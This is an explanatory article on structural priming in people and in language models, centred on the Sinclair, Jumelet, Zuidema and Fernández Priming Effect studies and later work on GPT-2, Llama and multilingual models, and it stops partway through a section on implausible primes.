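# Structural priming as a test of grammar in language models: the work of Sinclair, Jumelet, Zuidema and Fernández

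## Structural priming in people and why it was tried on language models

Structural priming is the tendency for a sentence structure to become more likely, or easier to process, after a sentence with the same structure. Psychologists have used it since the 1980s to study how people represent grammar. In *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) used it to test whether language models represent the structure of a sentence separately from its words. They found that many models show structural priming, but its strength also depends on what the sentences mean and which words they share.

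Arabella Sinclair and Jaap Jumelet contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Willem Zuidema and Raquel Fernández of the University of Amsterdam. It first circulated in 2021 and came out in 2022 in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. It is also the second chapter of Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which Zuidema and Fernández supervised.

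### Bock's picture-description experiments

The title echoes "Syntactic Persistence in Language Production", a 1986 paper by the psychologist Kathryn Bock. Others had already noticed that speakers repeat one another's phrasing. *Thirty years of structural priming* (Dell and Ferreira, 2016) describes an experiment in which callers telephoned shopkeepers to ask when they closed. Shopkeepers who heard "At what time do you close?" included the preposition in their answer ("At five") about 60% of the time, compared with 40% when the caller left out the "at". That result is hard to interpret because the shopkeepers may simply have been repeating the word "at".

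Bock's design removed most of the repeated words. According to *Structural Priming*, a review by Pickering and Ferreira (2008), she told participants that they were taking a memory test. They repeated a sentence aloud (the prime) and then described an unrelated picture; this description was the target. Some primes were datives, sentences about handing something over, which can take two forms in English. "A rock climber sold some cocaine to an undercover agent" has a prepositional object (PO). "A rock climber sold an undercover agent some cocaine" has a double object (DO). Speakers were more likely to say that a man was "reading a story to the boy" after the PO prime, and "reading the boy a story" after the DO prime. Bock found the same effect with active and passive sentences.

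Bock recorded 23% more PO than DO descriptions after PO primes, and 22% more DO than PO descriptions after DO primes, according to *The Effects of Animacy and Syntax on Priming*, a later developmental study. Other experiments of this type have produced smaller effects. In *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, Bock and Griffin (2000) gave 72 students a mixed list of sentences and line drawings in which primes and expected descriptions shared no content words. The students used a passive or a PO dative in 55% of their scorable descriptions after a prime of that form, and in 48% after a prime of the alternative form. So a prime makes a form a few percentage points more likely, but speakers still use both forms.

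Much of the work that followed went into ruling out explanations other than sentence structure. Bock found that passive primes did not encourage sentences like "the church is burning", as they should have if they simply drew attention to whatever is on the receiving end of an action and led speakers to mention it first. In 1989 Bock showed that the effect did not depend on repeating the word "to", since primes with "for" ("baking a cake for her boss") produced as many PO descriptions with "to" as primes with "to" did. Rhythm did not explain the effect either. "Susan brought a book to Stella" and "Susan brought a book to study" sound much alike but differ in structure, and only the first made PO descriptions more common.

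### The inference to a separate level of grammar

Psycholinguists infer from results like these that speakers represent sentence structure separately from words, meaning and rhythm. Something carries over from prime to target, and if it is none of these three, the prime must have affected the speaker's representation of structure.

Branigan and Pickering (2017), in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*, gave this inference its fullest defence. They argue that if sentence B influences the processing of sentence A more than sentence C does, then the representation of A resembles that of B more than that of C. They contrast this with linguists' usual evidence, native speakers' judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable. Those judgments separate possible sentences from impossible ones, but do not by themselves show how a possible sentence is structured. People also reject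 some sentences for reasons other than grammar, such as "The rat that the cat that the dog bit chased fled", which most theorists consider grammatical but too hard to process. Priming does not require participants to judge sentences, so it also works with small children.

Branigan and Pickering accept that a single experiment may not show which aspect of a sentence causes the priming. The PO and DO forms, for example, differ both in syntax and in the order in which they mention the thing given and the recipient. They therefore look for converging evidence. Among other cases, they cite Dutch, where the auxiliary and the main verb can come in either order ("was blocked" or "blocked was") with no difference in meaning, and speakers still tend to repeat the order they have just used.

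In *Priming is swell, but it's far from simple*, a commentary on the article, Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017) object that the main evidence for purely syntactic representations comes from datives and active-passive pairs. In both, surface syntax is perfectly confounded with thematic mapping, meaning which participant in the event fills which slot in the sentence. They grant that a few studies have primed syntax independently of thematic roles, but they cite an equally robust set that primed thematic roles independently of syntax, and they see no reason to treat syntax as primary. They also point out that priming is erratic, since some comprehension experiments have found none unless prime and target share a verb, while others have found plenty.

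Despite this objection, the evidence still suggests that speakers carry over something more abstract than the words. It is much less certain whether this is a phrase structure or an ordering of roles (giver, gift, receiver). The same doubt applies to the work on language models, because Sinclair and colleagues built their test sentences from the same two alternations. They seem to have been aware of this. They chose the term "structural" over "syntactic" priming because it also covers things like the linear position of semantic roles and the order of parts of speech.

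### Leftover activation or learning

There are two main explanations for structural priming. In the residual activation account, processing a prepositional-object (PO) sentence activates a stored PO pattern, and the leftover activation briefly makes that pattern easier to select again. In the implicit learning account, each sentence makes a small, lasting change to how the speaker builds sentences, without the speaker noticing.

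The accounts differ on how long priming should last. Activation should fade quickly. Bock and Griffin note that in one influential model of speech production, 87% of it is gone after one second and all of it after two. They therefore put unrelated sentences between the prime and the picture. The effect was 5, 8 and 7 percentage points with zero, one and two intervening sentences, which showed no sign of decay. In a second experiment with up to ten intervening sentences, priming of datives persisted, at 12 points with none, 7 with four and 10 with ten. The results for transitives (actives and passives) were much less consistent, at 16, minus 5 and 5, so the study's evidence for long-lasting priming comes mostly from the datives. Priming also did not last with every method. When participants completed written sentences instead of describing pictures, the effect disappeared after a single intervening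 sentence, which is why Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2000), in *Syntactic priming in spoken production*, called the evidence on persistence equivocal.

Later findings moved opinion towards the view that priming is a form of learning. Dell and Ferreira report that people with amnesia, who cannot form or retrieve explicit memories of the sentences they hear, show normal long-lasting priming. Another finding is the inverse frequency effect, in which rarer or less expected primes produce stronger priming.

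The inverse frequency effect favours learning as the explanation because a rarer structure produces a larger prediction error. Suppose that a speaker expects a passive one time in ten and an active nine times in ten, and that after each sentence these expectations move a small fraction of the way towards what actually came. When a passive comes, the expectation was 0.1 and the outcome counts as 1, so the error is 0.9. After an active, the error is only 0.1. The passive therefore shifts the speaker's expectations nine times as far. Any mechanism that learns from its own prediction errors will behave this way. Leftover activation should make a pattern easier to reuse whether it is common or rare, so it explains the effect only with a further assumption about where each pattern starts from.

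The evidence is still mixed. Dell and Ferreira describe a 2016 study by Segaert and colleagues in which passive primes strongly influenced what speakers chose to say and active primes did not, as error-driven learning predicts. But when the same researchers measured how quickly people began to speak, the active primes sped them up and the passive primes did not. Segaert and colleagues explained both results with a model that has a short-term and a long-term component. Repeating the verb makes priming much stronger, but only briefly, which also suggests two components. Both accounts may well be right about different parts of the effect.

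### Unsettled evidence on grammar in language models

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The guest threw the" it might give "ball" a fair probability and "of" almost none. Multiplying the probabilities of each word in a sentence, given the words before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence. The negative logarithm of that probability is the sentence's surprisal, which is higher for less expected sentences. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to make the words of a very large body of text as probable as possible, without anyone supplying rules of grammar.

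In 2021 it was still an open question whether such a network nevertheless acquires grammar, and Sinclair and colleagues review the evidence on both sides. Much of the positive evidence came from probing, in which researchers train a small extra program, called a diagnostic classifier, to detect a property of a word from the network's internal states, such as whether it is a noun or which other word it depends on. Sinclair and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema for the technique. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to make predictions. They credit Voita and Titov with pointing out this weakness.

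Another method uses only the model's behaviour. Researchers present two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the boy writes" and "the boy write", and check whether the model gives the correct one the higher probability. Consistently passing such tests suggests that a model has learned number agreement, but a model could also pass this one by matching the verb to the nearest noun. Detecting that shortcut requires a harder sentence, such as "the boy near the cars writes". The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which alternative explanations the researchers thought of and ruled out. Sinclair and colleagues, citing Vamvas and Sennrich, call this a matter of judgment that varies between constructions.

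Several papers from 2020 and 2021, including work by Sinha and colleagues, reported that some models were surprisingly insensitive to word order. In English, only word order distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so a model that barely reacts to reordering can hardly be relying on syntax. Other studies found that models relied on superficial cues or handled negation poorly. Sinclair and colleagues concluded that the positive evidence was converging but not yet conclusive.

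Priming looked like a useful addition because it combines features of both methods. It measures behaviour, as the paired sentences do, so anything it detects has affected the model's predictions. Like probing, it also gives some information about what the model retained from the first sentence, because it measures the model's predictions on a second sentence with different words.

### Priming with and without further training

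Priming is the effect of one experience on the next, but *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) observes that language models have no concept of time. To test them for priming, researchers first had to decide what would count as having encountered a sentence earlier.

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models*, treated priming as further training. They took 75 trained LSTMs, models that read a text word by word while updating a running memory, and trained each one a little more on 20 sentences with the same structure. They then measured how far surprisal fell on 50 new sentences, which shared only function words and a few modifiers with the 20. If training on structure X makes structure Y less surprising, the model presumably represents the two in similar ways. *Overestimation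 of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020), which re-examined the study, restates the reasoning that a model which can be primed for a structure must be able to recognise it, and so must have learned a representation of it.

The structures were five kinds of relative clause ("the conspiracy that the employee welcomed", "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee" and so on), plus two kinds of sentence with joined verbs and nearly the same vocabulary. Surprisal fell most on sentences that were initially the most surprising, which would make rare structures look easy to prime, so Prasad and colleagues estimated this relationship with a linear regression and subtracted it.

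For all seven structures, training on a structure helped most with new sentences of that structure. Training on one kind of relative clause also helped more with other kinds than with the joined-verb sentences. The different kinds of relative clause do not look alike on the surface, but they all contain a gap, a place where a noun phrase is understood but not spoken. Prasad and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models track abstract properties of sentences. Two of their other findings fit that interpretation less well. The ability to track such properties declined as the amount of original training text grew, and they found no evidence that models with more of this ability were better at subject-verb agreement.

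The method Prasad and colleagues used also has a risk, which they acknowledge. Twenty sentences from one template share more than their syntax. A model might learn that the third word is usually "that", or that sentences are now nine words long, and surprisal would then fall for reasons that have little to do with relative clauses. The researchers varied the templates with optional adjectives and adverbs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

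Sinclair and colleagues did not change the model's weights, so any influence of the prime on the target has to come from how the model processes the text it is given. They placed the prime directly before the target, separated by a full stop, and had the model process both as one text. Because these models cannot see pictures like those Bock's participants described, the team instead compared the log probability of a fixed target sentence after a prime of the same structure with its log probability after a prime of the other structure, as Jumelet (2022) explains in *Probing by Priming*. This procedure takes less computation than retraining, and it tests whether structure that the model learned to represent in training remains active as it processes later text. Sinclair and colleagues liken this to residual activation in people, whereas Prasad and colleagues had modelled implicit learning.

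## How priming was measured and which models showed it

### The Priming Effect

Sinclair and colleagues express their comparison of the two primes as a single number, the Priming Effect (PE):

PE = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

T_X is a target with structure X. P_X is the congruent prime, which shares that structure, and P_Y is the incongruent prime, which has the same content in the other structure. The bar means "given". Each term is a sum over the target's tokens (words or parts of words):

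log P(T_X | P_X) = Σ log P(token i | P_X, tokens before i)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "The guest threw the pot to the lady" has a log probability of −40.0 after "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker", which is also a PO sentence, and −40.7 after "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". The PE is then 0.7. If the logarithms are natural, the target is about twice as probable after the congruent prime (e^0.7 ≈ 2). Both probabilities are a few in a billion billion, which is normal for a particular sentence of this length. The average in PRIME-LM, the corpus that Sinclair and colleagues built, is around 10⁻¹⁸. A PE of zero means that the choice of prime made no difference, and a negative PE means that the target was more probable after the incongruent prime.

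The measure that Prasad and colleagues used in 2019 compared the effect of one structure on different targets, so it needed a regression to correct for how surprising each target was initially. That correction assumes a linear relationship with even scatter around it, and Sinclair and colleagues found that neither assumption held in their data. Their Priming Effect (PE) avoids the problem by comparing the same target after a congruent prime and after an incongruent one. If the target has a log probability of B with no prime, and the two primes change it by g and h respectively, the PE is (B + g) − (B + h), which simplifies to g − h because B cancels out. The PE has no neutral prime for comparison, so a positive value could mean that the congruent prime made the target more probable or that the incongruent prime made it less probable.

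### The core corpus

For their main test, Sinclair and colleagues needed primes and targets that shared a structure and as little else as possible. They generated these sentences from templates for two alternations, active/passive and PO/DO. The word lists contained 119 nouns, 48 transitive verbs for the actives and passives, and 16 ditransitive verbs for the datives. All the words were among the 5,000 most common in a large corpus of American English. The team labelled which kinds of noun each verb can take, and three native speakers checked a sample of the output. The team dropped a few verbs that sounded awkward in the DO form.

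The core corpus has 1,500 targets for each of the four structures. Each target appears with 10 different primes, giving 15,000 pairs per structure, and the reported PE is the average over those pairs. One dative item pairs the primes "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" with the target "The professor sent the tea to the band".

This item also illustrates the controls. Prime and target share no nouns or verbs. If one uses "a" or "an", the other uses "the", and if a PO prime has "for", the PO target has "to". The team also excluded pairs whose words people associate with each other, using norms from an experiment in which participants named the first words they thought of in response to a cue. Without this control, a prime about coffee might make a target about tea more probable regardless of structure.

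The dative pairs therefore have no words in common. Two passive sentences must share "by", because an English passive that names the agent needs it. Sinclair and colleagues varied the auxiliary, so that "The beer was purchased by the nurse" comes before "An engine is wrapped by a colonel". The sentences in a pair share a word only when both are passive, which makes the passive results slightly weaker evidence than the dative ones.

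### Results for GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo

The main test covered eleven Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Five were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019: Small, Medium, Large, XL and a compressed version. Three were DialoGPT models, which are GPT-2 models trained further on dialogue. The other three were GPT-Neo models, based on the design of GPT-3, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts).

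Sinclair and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. Priming is symmetrical if the PE is positive for both structures in an alternation, asymmetrical if it is positive for one and close to zero for the other, and biased if it is positive for one and negative for the other. In the biased case, one structure is the better prime for targets of either structure. The researchers compare this to a model that always chooses a plural verb, which would get every plural subject right without having learned agreement. They therefore count symmetrical and, to some extent, asymmetrical results as evidence of structural priming, but not biased ones.

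Most models showed some priming for most structures. Only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL were symmetrical on both alternations. The other GPT-2 models were symmetrical for actives and passives, but with datives they showed priming only for the DO form. DialoGPT Small was biased towards passives, so that even an active target was more probable after a passive prime than after an active one.

Priming varied a lot between items, which the averages don't show. For GPT-2 Large, one of the two best models, the target was more probable after the congruent prime in 60.5% of active, 81.0% of passive, 65.4% of PO and 72.1% of DO cases. These figures are clearly above the roughly 50% expected if structure made no difference, but about four in ten active targets were more probable after the passive prime.

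Larger models did not consistently show more priming. Models within each family shared the same training data and differed only in their number of parameters, so the comparison is fairly clean. No family showed a higher PE for both structures of an alternation as model size increased. In GPT-2, increasing the size evened out priming between the two dative structures. In DialoGPT, it removed the bias towards passives but produced a new one towards the DO form. The largest GPT-Neo model has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, yet its priming was not symmetrical on both alternations. Sinclair and colleagues concluded that size explains part of a model's sensitivity to priming, but that the rest probably depends on a more complex mix of factors in its architecture and training data.

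Sinclair and colleagues also tested two LSTMs and three masked models. The LSTMs showed no notable priming, but they were trained on sentences in shuffled order, so they could not learn that one sentence bears on the next. The researchers knew of no available LSTM trained on text in its original order, so they could not tell whether the architecture played any part. The masked models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), which learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it, all showed biased priming. The researchers suggest that these models may rely less on the prime because they have access to the rest of the target, but they describe the experiment as preliminary.

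### The skew towards double objects in larger models

Two years later, *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) repeated the dative test with GPT-2 Large and seven newer models of about 7 billion parameters. These were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, each with a version tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, and Zephyr, another tuned version of Mistral.

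The newer models were less balanced than GPT-2 Large. All of them were skewed towards the DO form, Llama 2's chat version most of all. People also often show stronger priming for one form, usually PO, but their priming is generally positive for both. Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to show that size causes the skew. They found no clear difference between the tuned models and the originals.

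The PO and DO effects were also negatively correlated across items (−0.72 to −0.77, depending on the model), so a prime-target pair with a large DO effect tended to have a small or negative PO effect. Only 26 to 38% of items had a positive PE for both PO and DO. The 2022 percentages for GPT-2 Large are compatible with such a low figure. If 65.4% of PO targets and 72.1% of DO targets are more likely after the congruent prime than after the incongruent one, the two groups need to overlap in only 37.5% of items.

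Part of this opposition comes from how the PE is calculated. The targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" share their first four words. If the log probability of those words is a after the PO prime and b after the DO prime, they contribute a − b to the PE of the PO target, for which the PO prime is congruent, and b − a to the PE of the DO target, for which the DO prime is congruent. If a is −18.0 and b is −17.5 (again invented numbers), the shared words subtract 0.5 from the PO effect and add 0.5 to the DO effect. These contributions cannot reflect a match in structure, because after those four words the target could still become either form.

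Jumelet and colleagues therefore scored the targets again, starting from the noun where they diverge ("ball" or "boy"). For Llama 2's chat version, the correlation weakened from −0.76 to −0.52 and priming became more balanced, but much of the skew remained. At the diverging noun, where studies of people already find priming, the models still mostly favoured one form. The most consistent and balanced priming came one word later, at the "to" of the PO target and the "the" before "ball" in the DO target. The models seem to settle on a structure later in the sentence than people do.

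The skew also looks less damaging beside the way psychologists usually measure priming, which is to count how often people choose one form over the other. For a model, the equivalent is the change in the log odds of the PO target over the DO target when a PO prime replaces a DO prime:

[log P(T_PO | P_PO) − log P(T_DO | P_PO)] − [log P(T_PO | P_DO) − log P(T_DO | P_DO)]

Rearranging the four terms gives PE(PO) + PE(DO), and the contributions of the shared words cancel exactly in this sum. A model with a PE of −0.3 for PO and 1.2 for DO would have a total of 0.9 and would count as primed in an experiment on choices. Sinclair and colleagues require a positive effect for each form, which is a stricter test than most experiments on people use.

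### Priming in generated sentences

All of these results come from sentences that the researchers wrote. A prime could double the probability of a very unlikely target, and the model might still never produce a sentence like it. Sinclair and colleagues accept that their method is closer to tests of comprehension than to Bock's experiments, in which people chose their own words.

Like the scoring studies, an early test of production found priming. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and Vicuna completed more sentences in the PO form after completing a PO prime than after a DO prime.

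Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, ran a much larger test on seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families. None had been instruction-tuned. Each model received a prime and the beginning of a second sentence, such as "The student sent the", and continued it by sampling randomly from its probabilities. The researchers kept the first complete sentence, and a classifier labelled it PO, DO or neither.

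They compared the rate of each form after a matching prime with its rate in three baselines: no prime, a prime that was not a dative, and a dative prime of the other form. In these comparisons, the prime and the second sentence were unrelated in meaning. A further condition made them coherent by reusing a person from the prime, so a sentence about giving a toy to a man might be followed by "The man sent the". The rates below are averages over the seven models.

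| What came before the unfinished sentence | PO completions | DO completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence that is not a dative | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A dative of the other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A dative of the same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A dative of the same form, coherent with the target | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Every model produced more of each form after a matching prime than in any of the three baselines. The third baseline is the most informative. A DO prime more than doubled the rate of PO completions, from 9.1% to 19.9%, presumably because any sentence about giving makes another one more likely. Over half of the apparent gain from a PO prime therefore does not depend on the PO form. The rest averages 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 3.8 in the smaller Qwen model to 11.2 in the larger one.

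Whether PO or DO shows more priming depends on whether the gain is measured in absolute or relative terms. Compared with a dative prime of the other form, a matching prime added 7.4 points for PO and 4.7 for DO, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. PO completions rose by 37%, while DO completions more than doubled, and this difference was significant. Pucci and colleagues link DO's larger relative gain to the inverse frequency effect, since the models produce that form less often. But against the other two baselines, the relative gains for PO and DO did not differ reliably.

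The rates can also be recalculated for datives alone, which is closer to the human experiments. The PO form made up 77.6% of datives with no prime, 86.5% after a PO prime and 68.9% after a DO prime. The two primes thus shifted the choice by almost the same amount in opposite directions, with little sign of the skew that appears when researchers score fixed targets.

Coherence added between 9.9 and 18.1 points for the DO form, depending on the model, and between 2.2 and 8.7 for PO. The smallest PO gain, in the larger Gemma model, was not significant. The coherent sentences repeat a noun from the prime, so the increase could come from the repeated word or from the connection in meaning, as Pucci and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also keeps the form of the prime fixed, so it cannot show whether coherence strengthens priming or just makes datives more common.

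The classifier is a weak point. It agreed with human annotators on 86 to 90% of completions, but most completions were not datives, and those were easier to label. For the smaller EuroLLM model, only half of the sentences the classifier labelled PO were PO. Pucci and colleagues also analysed 2,700 hand-labelled completions from three models. Unrelated PO primes again raised the PO rate above the no-prime rate in all three, but the increase was significant only in Phi-2, where the rate rose from 6% to 22%. For DO, the increases were only one or two points. With 100 completions per condition, the sample was too small to detect effects of the size in the table, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

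Research on dialogue has covered more structures than the dative. For *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) had sixteen Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, generate replies to replace one speaker's turns in human conversations. The study broke each turn down into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of a determiner and a noun. All sixteen models reused more rules from the turn they were answering than from a random turn in another conversation. But a reply usually stays on the topic of the previous turn, which alone could make the two more alike in grammar, and Eberstadt notes that the comparison does not separate this effect from priming. Pucci and colleagues could reduce this problem by using unrelated sentences and primes of the opposite form.

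## What makes priming in language models stronger or weaker

In ordinary text, sentences that share a structure often also share a topic and some words. Sinclair and colleagues tried to separate these influences in six further experiments on GPT-2 Large, one of the two models with the most even priming. Each experiment changed one property of the core corpus, where prime and target are unrelated in meaning and share almost no words.

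### Similar and repeated words

The first two experiments restored the similarities in meaning and wording between prime and target that the core corpus leaves out. Sinclair and colleagues treated two words as similar if people associate them and they also occur in similar contexts in large collections of text. Each example below has an active prime before a passive target, which is the incongruent case. The congruent prime has the same content in the passive.

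| What prime and target share | Prime | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Similar verbs | The chief struck the mayor. | A bishop was beaten by a hero. |
| Similar nouns | An actor broke a glass. | The bottle was wrapped by the actress. |
| Similar nouns and verbs | The student drank the wine. | A beer was prepared by a professor. |
| One noun | The girl smelled the chicken. | A chicken was prepared by a pilot. |
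| All nouns | The king smelled the wine. | A wine was drunk by a king. |
| Function words only | The soldier wanted the pie. | The book was carried by the manager. |
| The verb | A woman used a computer. | The iron was used by the father. |

Similar meanings strengthened priming for all four structures, though less for the PO form. A similar verb strengthened priming about as much as similar nouns did. Making all the content words similar added little to the effect of a similar verb, except for the DO form. However, only 228 active and passive pairs met that condition, compared with the usual 15,000 per structure.

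Repeating words had a much larger effect. Repeating the verb strengthened priming more than repeating one noun or all the nouns. For active and double-object targets, the largest increase came from repeating only the function words, such as "the" and "to". This was surprising because Bock had found that priming in people does not depend on repeating "to".

As a ceiling for these increases, the team calculated the Priming Effect (PE) for a prime identical to the target, since language models tend to repeat whole sentences. The PE was 2.5 for actives, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for PO and 10.1 for DO. If the logarithms are natural, an active sentence is about 12 times as probable after itself as after its passive version, and a DO sentence is about 24,000 times as probable after itself as after its PO version. None of the conditions with repeated words reached the ceiling for its structure.

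### Whether repetition explains priming

Word repetition cannot fully explain structural priming in language models, because the dative pairs in the core corpus share no words and GPT-2 Large still showed priming for both forms. The PE also removes the simplest kind of repetition effect. "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" contain the same words apart from "for". If a target also mentions a pilot, both primes make that word more likely, and the two increases largely cancel out.

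Repeating a word can still raise the Priming Effect (PE) if the word's position matters. In the double-object (DO) prime "gave the lady the cake", the second "the" comes straight after a noun. A model that copies short sequences would then favour "the" after "gave the boy", which is how a DO target continues. Only the prepositional-object (PO) prime contains the preposition, so a shared "to" can increase PO priming through repetition alone.

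Jumelet and colleagues examined the effect of repeated words in more detail in their 2024 study. Repeated words of any kind made priming stronger and more balanced between the two dative forms. When prime and target shared nouns, priming increased only at the repeated nouns. A shared verb had a broader effect. After a double-object prime with the same verb, the models gave more probability to a recipient as the next noun, and after a prepositional-object prime, to the thing given.

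They then used a regression to predict the PE of 30,000 items, half from the core corpus and half from the sets with similar or repeated words. The predictors included similarity, repetition, the surprisal of each sentence and the form each verb usually takes. The coefficients for repeated words were as follows.

| Repeated word | Effect on PO priming | Effect on DO priming |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 1.49 | 1.54 |
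| Determiners ("a", "the") | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Preposition ("to", "for") | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Subject noun | −0.15 | 0.46 |

Determiners were the strongest predictor of DO priming, ahead of the verb. The preposition mattered much less for DO targets, which do not contain one. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026), an experiment on people, found that repeating the verb strengthened priming but repeating the subject did not. The models therefore resemble people in how much the verb matters but differ in their sensitivity to function words.

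The regression explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming (R² of 0.257 for PO and 0.227 for DO). Jumelet and colleagues attribute much of the rest to other factors or more complex interactions. The fitting procedure also did not converge for either form, so the exact coefficients are less reliable than the general pattern.

Repetition is also linked to priming when models write their own sentences. Pucci and colleagues found that completions with the same structure as the prime repeated more of its wording. When prime and target were unrelated, Phi-2's completions scored an average of 6.7 on BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, if they had the prime's structure, and 4.3 if they didn't. This is a correlation, so repeating the structure may encourage the model to repeat words, or the reverse.

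### Priming from one language to another

A stricter way to exclude repeated words is to put the prime and the target in different languages. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) did this in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, testing seven models from the XGLM and PolyLM families. They took their sentences from eight experiments on bilingual people that paired English with Dutch, Spanish, German, Greek or Polish. They also reversed the direction of four of them, which gave twelve sets.

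For each prime, the researchers calculated how the model divided its probability between the two targets. In their invented example, after a PO prime the PO target has a probability of 0.04 and the DO target 0.01, so the PO share is 80%. After a DO prime the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02, so the PO share is 60%. The researchers counted a higher PO share after the PO prime as priming.

Most of the models showed significant priming in eight of the twelve sets. Priming was most reliable between English and Dutch, where all seven models showed it in three of the four sets and six showed it in the fourth. It was much weaker between English and German, where one model showed a significant effect from German to English and two did from English to German. Only one model showed priming from English to Polish, and only two showed it from English to Greek. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the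 models may have had too little training in Polish and Greek, or that priming of word order is weaker in languages with freer word order.

Repeated function words can produce what looks like structural priming in a language a model hardly knows, but they cannot explain the priming found between languages. The two PolyLM models had no Greek in their training data, yet they showed priming from one Greek sentence to another. The passive sentences all contained the word "από" ("by"), and the researchers think the models were probably just predicting that it would appear again. Between Greek and English, where no such word could recur, neither PolyLM model showed priming, but all five XGLM models showed it from Greek to English.

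Individual words may still influence priming across languages. A model may have learned that Dutch "door" corresponds to English "by", so that a passive prime in one language makes the other language's word more likely. Michaelov and colleagues raise another possibility, that the model represents the two structures separately and has learned that they tend to occur together. They consider this less plausible across languages than within one, though a model could learn it from text that switches between languages. They also compared only the direction of the effects with the human results, so the study does not show how much of the priming within a language would remain without shared words.

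### Hierarchy or a sequence of word classes

A prime and target in the core corpus have the same sequence of word classes even when they share no words. "The nurse purchased the beer" and "A boy judged an adult" both consist of a determiner, a noun, a verb, a determiner and a noun. A model could show priming by continuing this sequence, without grouping the words into phrases.

Sinclair and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two possibilities by making some of the noun phrases longer. "A lady with a red bag chased a minister" has a different sequence of word classes from "The physician judged the leader", but both consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. If GPT-2 Large represents sentences at the level of phrases, the extra words inside a phrase should not affect priming, and studies suggest that they do not in people. If it tracks only the full sequence of word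 classes, priming should disappear.

The researchers lengthened one noun phrase in the prime, in the target or in both. For example, they lengthened both in the pair "The bad adult with the hat raised the knife" and "A son was helped by an author from Cuba". Priming remained positive for all four structures in every condition, but it weakened in several. A longer prime, for instance, clearly reduced priming for passive targets but did not affect active ones.

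This is why the researchers claim only "some degree" of hierarchical structure. If the representation were purely hierarchical, priming would not decrease, and they acknowledge that the repeated sequences may have caused part of the priming in the core corpus. The remaining priming is not conclusive evidence of hierarchy either, because the change leaves much of the sequence intact. When the longer phrase is the subject, everything from the verb onwards is as simple as before. A passive also keeps its auxiliary, verb and "by" next to each other, however long the noun phrases are. A model that tracks short sequences of word classes could therefore still show priming, though less than before.

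Completions that models write are less uniform. Pucci and colleagues report that about 70% were longer than the prime, which they take as evidence that the models do more than repeat a sequence of word classes. But a model can also produce a longer completion by repeating the sequence and then adding words at the end.

### Distance and number of primes

Sinclair and colleagues ran two experiments on how priming changes with distance and repeated exposure. To test distance, they placed the prime at different positions in a context of four sentences and filled the other positions with short sentences such as "you might come" and "he did remain". Priming was much stronger when the prime was close to the target. At the greatest distance, it was still fairly strong for actives and passives but had dropped sharply for datives. Bock and Griffin had found nearly the opposite in people, with priming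 lasting more reliably for datives.

To test the effect of the number of primes, the team placed one to five sentences of the same structure before the target. Priming increased with each added sentence for all four structures.

The formulas for these experiments differ from the standard PE in one important way. With Z for the fillers, they are:

Distance: log P(T_X | Z P_X Z) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

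Number: log P(T_X | P_X P_X …) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

In both, the first term has a longer context than the second, which contains a single incongruent prime. If the team calculated the effects as printed, part of them may come from the extra text. For five primes, the formula is equivalent to the sum of two differences:

[log P(T_X | five P_X) − log P(T_X | five P_Y)] + [log P(T_X | five P_Y) − log P(T_X | P_Y)]

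Only the first difference compares the two structures. The second measures how much four more sentences of the wrong structure raise the target's probability. They could well raise it, since five short sentences about people doing things to objects make another such sentence more likely. Suppose the target has a log probability of −41 after one incongruent prime, −39 after five incongruent ones and −38 after five congruent ones. The formula gives an effect of 3, but 2 of that comes from adding incongruent primes, so it doesn't reflect matching structure.

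This problem affects the distance results less because the context always has four sentences, so its length cannot explain why a nearer prime has more influence. The length could still shift all the values up or down, including the fairly high ones for distant actives and passives. An incongruent prime might also have more influence when it is nearer, which the formula does not measure. Placing an incongruent prime in the same position, among the same fillers, would settle both questions.

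### Implausible primes and surprising primes

The sixth experiment used primes that were grammatical but made no sense, such as "The newspaper grabbed the pot" or "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate". If GPT-2 Large represented structure independently of meaning, these should have worked as well as sensible primes. Ivanova and colleagues had found that, in people, normal sentences and anomalous ones like "The waitress brunks the book to the monk" produced similar priming.

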